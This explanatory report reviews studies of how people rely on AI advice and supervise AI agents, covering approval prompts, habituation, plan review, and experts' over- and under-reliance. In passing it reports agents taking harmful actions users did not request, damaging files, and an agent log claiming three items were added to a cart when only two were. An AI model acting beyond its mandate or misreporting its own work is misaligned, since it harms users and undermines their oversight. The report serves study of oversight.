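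Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson about ChatGPT led high school seniors to ignore more of its correct suggestions, but didn't significantly reduce how many wrong ones they adopted. The students solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, and half of the suggestions were wrong. For the lesson, some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions.

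Warnings can also lower people's general trust in AI without protecting them from a particular false claim. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. An advance warning reduced trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the false information reduced the article's influence, but only the correction and the advance warning together eliminated it. However, someone has to find an error before they can correct it, and users deciding whether to trust an AI's output don't yet know whether it contains one.

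In medicine, the usual short disclaimer also failed in a randomised trial, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026).

More detailed warnings have stronger effects on attitudes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards on the risks of using language models for health information. Some of the 500 participants read about general risks and others about risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds, so the cards took longer to get through than a one-line disclaimer.

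On average, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Compared with the disclaimer, they raised this confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among people less inclined to analytical thinking. Confidence is an imperfect measure because people can feel sure about a bad decision. In the disclaimer group, participants who understood language models less were more confident and trusted the models more.

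Warnings about a particular task may work better if users believe them and have time to act on them. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both tasks. Those who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students verified the answers. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematical ability, and some said the time limit had affected how often they checked.

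The result for summaries is encouraging because checking, unlike suspicion alone, can help people tell correct output from incorrect output. But the benefit depends on how many errors the students' checks found. Each extra check takes as long as an ordinary one, so a warning that takes seconds to read may add several minutes of work if people follow it.

Motivation seems to matter as well as awareness. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations after courts warned them. Scientific American reports an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School in which people received feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones. Both measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

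## Approving an agent's plans and actions while it works

Confidence scores and explanations usually come with a finished answer. When an agent can file forms or buy things, its user also has to make decisions while it works. The homeowner with the leaking pipe might first see the agent's plan for the claim, then a request to open a folder of photographs, then a request to submit the form. The insurer may already have the claim by the time the homeowner reads the final report.

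### Where a user can step in

A user can change the plan before the agent starts, approve or refuse single actions, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the result. What the user can see differs each time:

| Decision | What the user sees | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The choices it will make within each step |
| Approving an action | One proposed action | What the action will change |
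| Interrupting | The work so far, if the user is watching | Errors that look like normal progress |
| Reviewing the result | The outcome and a record of the steps | Sources the agent never opened |

The plan for the claim might be to read the policy, collect the photographs, describe the damage and submit the form. The owner could read this carefully and find nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't yet made the mistake of calling the leak "sudden".

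An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one particular action. It appears closer to the point where a mistake would happen than a plan does, but it may still not show the mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents' prompts show a command rather than its effect on the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't display. A user has the same problem if an agent asks "Submit claim form?" without showing what it wrote under "cause of damage".

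Users can only interrupt an agent in time if they notice that something is going wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and questioned 73 experienced users. The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who only considered it plausible did. These ratings are opinions, not tests of what people notice. Constant watching is also slow, and one Reddit user complained that it made the work take several times longer than doing it alone.

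The results of small tasks are easier to review. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave agents fairly small tasks, so they could choose whether to watch and had less to review afterwards. The homeowner could also keep the task small by asking the agent to draft the claim and then stop.

Users can also make some decisions in advance. The homeowner, for example, might set a rule that the agent must show the full text before sending anything to the insurer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant takes 18 actions over a simulated day of email, appointments and travel. One group of participants allows or denies every action, another lets the assistant decide when to ask, and a third sets standing rules first. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),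 software practitioners set limits beforehand, follow the work or review it afterwards, depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

### How often users approve prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

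A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If 97% of proposed actions were safe, a user who judged every one perfectly would also approve 97%. To know whether Claude Code's users are more like Ben, who could tell right answers from wrong ones, or Ann, who accepted just as many answers but couldn't, we would need to know which actions they refused.

Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention a requirement, so the 39% figure for plans doesn't show how many were flawed or whether users found the flawed ones.

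Even so, the difference suggests that people look more closely at plans than at approval prompts. A plan typically comes once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done much work, while a prompt comes in the middle of a task, and refusing it may stop the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, which would make a refusal more useful to the agent.

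Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still saw.

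### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it ran nothing dangerous.

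Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With 1,053 people, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the overall detection rate of 13.6% by more than about 2 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether it applies to ordinary use, where the rate could be higher or lower. Testers who weren't working on their own projects had less to lose and knew less about the files, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes may be harder to recognise.

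Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figure to explain why new sessions would stop asking for approval by default. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few testers would stop nearly every such command or many would each stop about one in seven. An employer could solve the problem by choosing better reviewers only in the first case.

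The fall from 17% to 5% also has more than one explanation. Testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing the dangerous one may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Showing the dangerous prompt at a random point would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor did so.

If the fall was real, testers may have become worse at telling safe commands from dangerous ones, or just more willing to approve any command. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts overall, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 early in the session to 0.2 later. But if their refusals of safe commands dropped from 3% to 0.5%, d′ would have stayed at about 0.9 and only their threshold for refusing would have changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused.

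Evidence from real use also suggests that approval prompts let harmful actions through. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. Both sources cover cases where something had probably gone wrong, so neither gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

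### Habituation and rare errors

Habituation is the weakening of people's response to something they encounter repeatedly. When almost every approval prompt is harmless, a user who approves a hundred of them without reading gets the same result as one who reads them all, and saves time. The user gets no sign that their attention has weakened until a harmful action comes up, and perhaps not even then.

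Some of this is a reasonable response to rare errors. Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 200 commands a day, one in 2,000 commands is dangerous, and reading each takes five seconds. The user spends about 17 minutes a day reading and sees a dangerous command once every ten working days. At $30 an hour, that is about $83 of the user's time for each dangerous command shown.

By the rule for checking, reading the prompts is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. A user who catches 80% of dangerous commands should read them if such a command would do more than about $104 of harm on average. For a user who catches 13.6%, the threshold is about $610. Users who catch fewer dangerous commands therefore have less reason to read the prompts, and reading less carefully weakens that reason further.

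Asking less often could help. If the same agent asked about only one action in 20, and those included all the dangerous ones, the user would read ten prompts a day. Reading them would be worthwhile even for someone who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, if the average harm exceeded about $31. The user might also catch more dangerous commands, since the testers did best when they had seen few prompts. But the agent, or whatever decides when to ask, would have to recognise risky actions.

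Users' past approvals are a poor guide to which actions an agent should ask about. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that stops asking about actions the user always approves could turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent permission. It recommends making an action's consequences clearer, including whether the user can reverse it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes flagging low-quality approvals, deliberately adding friction, and removing incentives to approve by default.

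Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default replaced most approval prompts with an automated check. Users still judge the plan, the result and any blocked action that the agent refers to them.

### What experienced users do differently

Experienced users were already giving up step-by-step approval before that change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

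Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. On this reading, experienced users direct their attention better. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic used Claude itself to judge success.

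The figures could also reflect growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

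Users can step in by refusing a prompt or by interrupting the agent, but those with automatic approval can only interrupt. Total supervision could therefore fall even as interruptions rise. For example, if a new user sees five prompts in a turn and refuses each with a probability of 3%, they will refuse at least one in about 14% of such turns, on top of any interruptions.

Longer turns could also produce more interruptions even if users don't watch more closely. A user with a 5% chance of interrupting in a given stretch of time has a nearly 10% chance over twice that time. Experienced users may give the agent longer jobs, and Anthropic mentions that they may attempt harder ones.

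The differences between new and experienced users could come partly from who kept using the agent. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day. People who disliked working this way may have stopped long before reaching that many.

To tell whether users are targeting their interruptions better or becoming complacent, researchers would need to know which turns were going wrong as well as how often users interrupt. Suppose 60 turns in every 1,000 go wrong and an experienced user interrupts 90, a rate of 9%. Those 90 interruptions could stop 45 of the 60 faulty turns, which would show well-targeted attention, or only five, which is no better than interrupting at random.

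Researchers could find this out by planting harmless errors in the work of new and experienced users, as in the tester study, and counting how many each group stops. They would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and length, and preferably follow the same people over time. It would also help to know whether people reserve automatic approval for work they can undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how acceptance rates change with fatigue. If tired users approve more actions of every kind, including risky ones, that would be evidence of complacency.

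Even a clear answer for programmers might not apply to household paperwork. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, whereas in some other fields checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it. An experienced programmer can let the agent finish and then run the program, but the homeowner can't test a claim form before sending it to the insurer.

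### Plans that look right

The high rejection rate for plans might suggest that users should concentrate on checking plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans and whether their involvement improves the results. Its 248 participants supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Three of the agent's six original plans were flawed.

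The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could supervise its execution, which gave four groups of about 60. People who supervised execution saw each proposed action and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

The table shows how many of the people who couldn't edit each original plan trusted it, and how often each group ended with a correct result.

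| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: edited plan | Correct: supervised execution | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 96% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
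| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time on average. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly organised and seemed to cover what the task required. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

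Letting users edit the plan had mixed effects. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Some people fixed this by splitting the step, which raised the success rate from zero to a little over 10%. But editing lowered the average quality of each of the three plans that were already correct, and in the alarm task it significantly reduced the share of correct results.

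Supervising execution clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Some people caught this, but more than three-quarters of those supervising still ended up with a wrong result.

Averaged over the six tasks, 54% of results were correct when people weren't involved, 47% when they could only edit the plan, 53% when they could only supervise execution and 56% when they could do both. These differences weren't statistically significant. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust better match the quality of the plan or result, and both made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

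The trip to Japan also shows that a good plan can lead to a bad result. About a third of the best-rated plans led to a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. Conversely, the flawed plan for paying the credit card usually worked. People who expected a correct outcome were therefore right more often than not, but He and colleagues counted trust in that plan as a mistake.

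The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date. Some of the flaws also depended on the experiment's rules, such as one action per step. Participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun. A newer agent would probably write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws would be no easier to see, and people who rarely met one might look less carefully.

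### Supervising agents that browse and shop

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of an agent that works on ordinary websites. The tasks were everyday, but all the participants worked at a large technology firm and most already knew about agents, so they weren't typical household users.

In the first study, people supervised the agent as it added a pizza to an online cart, collected recipes and worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Even so, the final answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the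 correct answer.

The pizza task usually went well. In the one failed attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Someone who checks an agent's work by reading its log can miss an error that would be obvious on the website.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using different summaries. They recognized wrong results as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it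 misread the page.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the list with links to the agent's full record and compared this new version with the ordinary display. Each participant judged four results with each version, half of them wrong, and could use the web freely. Accuracy was 77% with the new version and 73% with the old one. Judging from the study's averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each version, and the small improvement came from rejecting fewer correct ones.

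With the new version, people took an average of 230 seconds when they caught an error, compared with 271 before. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before. One possible cause of the higher confidence is the green tick that appeared beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong.

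Participants still valued the list of assumptions, because it revealed choices they hadn't known about. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. If a similar list included the agent's assumption that the leak was sudden, the homeowner could correct it before the agent filed the claim.

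## Why domain experts trust AI too much and too little

In some studies, experts judge AI output better than people who, like the homeowner, know little about the field. But caseworkers, radiologists, physicians and lawyers have all accepted wrong AI output that they had the training to question. Caseworkers and radiologists have also underused output that was better than their own judgement.

### Caseworkers who made both errors

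Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs in social services* that the same group of experts trusted AI both too much and too little. They tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

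A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that each caseworker's chatbot was right on between 53% and 100% of the questions.

Even the least accurate chatbots improved caseworkers' accuracy on average. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with suggestions averaged 57% when the chatbot was right 53–73% of the time, 73% when it was right 80–93% of the time, and 76% when it was right 96–100% of the time.

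Gosciak and colleagues compared right and wrong suggestions using the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these questions correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
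| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions on easy questions cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to about 30%, a fall of three-fifths (Gosciak and colleagues say about two-thirds). Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right alone.

On hard questions, which had four or five options each, caseworkers without suggestions did no better than guessing, so they had almost nothing to lose by following the chatbot. Yet caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on them, which means they rejected about a third of its correct answers.

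The researchers sorted the questions by how well the control group had done on them. This probably exaggerates the effects of suggestions, because a question was more likely to count as easy if a few people in the control group happened to guess it right. The result for easy questions is also based on only four questions. But neither problem explains why caseworkers rejected so many correct answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

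### Why better chatbots brought smaller gains

Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's when the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a is the chatbot's accuracy, r is how often caseworkers are right after a right suggestion, and w is how often they are right after a wrong one, then

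caseworkers' accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

On the 35 questions in the table, r was about 0.73 and w about 0.19. If those figures stay the same, making the chatbot 10 points more accurate makes caseworkers only about 5 points more accurate. Caseworkers partly make up for the right suggestions they reject by correcting the chatbot's mistakes. As the chatbot improves, they have fewer mistakes to correct but go on rejecting right suggestions. With a perfect chatbot, their accuracy would equal the share of its suggestions they follow.

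Caseworkers could do better by following a good chatbot more often than a bad one, but they couldn't tell which they had. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Whether they agreed seems to have depended more on the person than on the suggestion, since those who had agreed with the chatbot more often in the past were more likely to agree with it again.

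The formula gives a straight line rather than a plateau. Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 3 points between the middle and best groups of chatbots, about half the rise the line predicts. But only 17 people had a chatbot from the middle group, so the difference may be due to chance.

When a chatbot is highly accurate, caseworkers make more errors by rejecting its right suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions like those in the table. Caseworkers would get about 24 of those 90 wrong. They would also get about eight of the other ten wrong, but they would have missed six of those without any suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues likewise conclude that unused right suggestions are the larger problem. However, this count weights every question equally, and a mistake about whether a client qualifies at all can do more harm than one about a small deduction.

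The experiment differs from ordinary work in ways that could raise or lower these figures. For each question, the researchers chose the most helpful right suggestion and the most plausible wrong one from answers that language models had produced, so the errors may have been unusually hard to spot. At work, caseworkers could look up the policy, but they would also have to write their own questions and read less tidy answers. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had developed a real chatbot for these caseworkers. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions without the options.

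The groups at each level of chatbot accuracy were small. For example, seven people had a chatbot that was right 73% of the time, and 19 had a perfect one. The 80% figure is therefore a rough estimate of where the gap begins. About 37% of participants also failed an attention check, but the results were similar among those who passed.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than most of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI dates from 2019, so its accuracy is out of date, but how the radiologists used its advice is still informative.

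The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many lung and heart conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's estimates brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's on average, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history, however, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' combined opinion.

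To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own:

log(new odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give its estimate when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined this evidence correctly with their own estimate would give each a weight of 1. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own estimate a weight (d) of 0.88. If a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance of disease and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by nine, the correct new estimate is 90%. With these weights, the radiologist would reach only 64%.

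The radiologists became less accurate when the AI's estimate was in the uncertain middle range. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who make only this error still benefit from the advice, because whenever it changes their decision, the new decision is better. In the model that best fits the results, the radiologists treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

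Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But both estimates are based on the same image, and the AI's is lower, so the radiologist should probably lower the 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence would instead raise the 60% to about 67%, using the weights above.

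Agarwal and colleagues calculate that anyone who ignored the overlap would revise their judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI made the radiologists less accurate. A person can therefore give AI advice too little weight in general and still follow it when it should have moved them the other way.

Because of these errors, showing radiologists the AI's estimate was seldom the best way to use it. In the researchers' calculations, the best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its estimate. If radiologists had correctly combined the estimate with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to radiologists who could see it.

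Evidence from live clinical work is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, both radiologist and AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. Some of those radiologists may have been wrong to overrule the AI, but treatment can also clear a clot before the next scan, so the 54% isn't an error rate.

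### Radiologists and physicians who followed wrong advice

In other experiments, radiologists followed an AI too readily. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

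| Radiologists | Ratings correct after a right suggestion | Ratings correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how well the readers would have done alone, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion. The researchers also chose the share of wrong suggestions instead of taking it from a real product, and readers might use a system with fewer errors differently.

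Some experts miss errors because they look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The AI seems to have made them less vigilant, as the aid did with Skitka's students.

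Trials of language models have found both missed benefits and harm. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work through cases with either a language model or their usual resources. The model, which is now old, didn't significantly improve the physicians' reasoning scores, although it scored higher when it worked alone. The physicians therefore missed some of the benefit it could have given them.

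In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians trust AI too much. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group got advice without errors, while the other got advice into which the researchers had inserted serious clinical mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI were therefore not enough to protect physicians from the flawed advice.

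A later trial tested whether better information about the advice would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to set their general expectations. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating for the advice, shown with a coloured traffic light and based on the average judgement of three other language models.

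The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The researchers tested the two kinds of information together, and the difference in total scores doesn't show whether physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more correct advice, or both.

### Lawyers and software developers

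Lawyers who accept citations fabricated by AI show a different kind of overreliance from radiologists, because they can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. A radiologist may look hard at a mammogram and still be unsure whether the AI is right. By the rule for checking, a lawyer should check every citation, because a check is quick and likely to catch a fabrication, and missing one could cause a large loss.

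Some lawyers still don't check the citations AI gives them. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited cases that did not exist. After learning that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised in a filing not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions on AI errors. By about the end of May 2026, it listed more than 1,400 from the previous three years. Charlotin said that growth had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. At that rate, the database would have gained roughly another 500 by October.

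The total includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't a count of careless lawyers. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. This kind of database can't reveal underreliance either, because a lawyer who ignores a sound argument from an AI leaves no invented case for a judge to find.

Experienced software developers have misjudged how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

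That trial measured time rather than whether developers accepted wrong code, so it is mainly relevant to deciding what to delegate. Experience may not correct such a mistake, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. The finding of a slowdown may be out of date. In early 2026, METR reported that newer data pointed towards a speed-up, but considered the estimate unreliable because some developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

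### What causes the errors

Experts may reject good advice because they are overconfident in their own judgement, and there is some evidence for this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, participants gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own view. That is reasonable when the confidence is justified. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed the 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate without AI, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy gained more from using it.

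Martin's measure treats underconfidence as just as bad as overconfidence, though, so his result isn't specific to overconfidence. The result is also a correlation, so better-calibrated radiologists may have differed in other ways. Overconfidence seems a poor explanation for the caseworkers' errors on hard questions. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material, and the caseworkers reported that about half the questions didn't reflect situations they dealt with day to day.

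The evidence is stronger that radiologists treat AI advice as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues compared this explanation with models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap, and it fit the data clearly better. It also explains why uncertain predictions did harm, which underweighting alone can't. However, the researchers inferred the error from a statistical model, and they studied only one profession and one AI. They had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, so knowing this wasn't enough to prevent the error. An experiment could test the explanation directly by teaching some radiologists how to allow for the shared image.

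General expertise may also help people less with a particular case than they or their employers expect. The caseworkers knew the field, but each had to cover many programmes, and their questions came from areas where government agencies make mistakes. Their years of experience were only weakly related to their scores. Clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, while AI predictions did not, which suggests that information about the patient added something general skill couldn't. Neither experiment establishes that experts mistook general expertise for knowledge of the particular case. The caseworkers seem to have recognised that much of the material was unfamiliar, but they still couldn't tell when to follow the chatbot.

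When people can't judge the advice itself, they may rely on their general attitude to AI. Scientific American describes a February 2026 study in which people classified images with guidance that was right half the time. Among participants who believed the guidance came from AI, those with positive attitudes to AI did worse than those with less favourable attitudes. Attitudes to AI made no such difference among participants who believed the guidance came from humans. The participants weren't necessarily experts, but the result fits the caseworkers' steady rates of agreement.

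Time pressure is a plausible cause of unchecked citations. The direct evidence is that some of the Boston University students said the time limit had affected their checking, but nobody has used the database to show how rushed the lawyers were. Experts also make both errors without a deadline. Agarwal and colleagues set no time limit, although most of the radiologists were paid a fixed amount per case and so had a reason to work quickly. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot's suggestions and 38 without, so they didn't use it to save time.

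Fear of liability could make experts trust AI too much or too little. A radiologist worried about a lawsuit might follow every AI warning, or might refuse to rule out a disease based on an AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's. The data didn't fit, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a disease a very low probability. But the cases were old and nobody could sue over a mistake, so liability could still affect radiologists' decisions in a hospital.

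Accountability for mistakes might also make experts more careful. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports Dratsch's view that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their decisions. The lawyers were personally responsible for their filings, yet some continued after a court had warned them, which is a reason for caution about this view. But the prospect of a sanction may have deterred many others, who wouldn't appear in the database.

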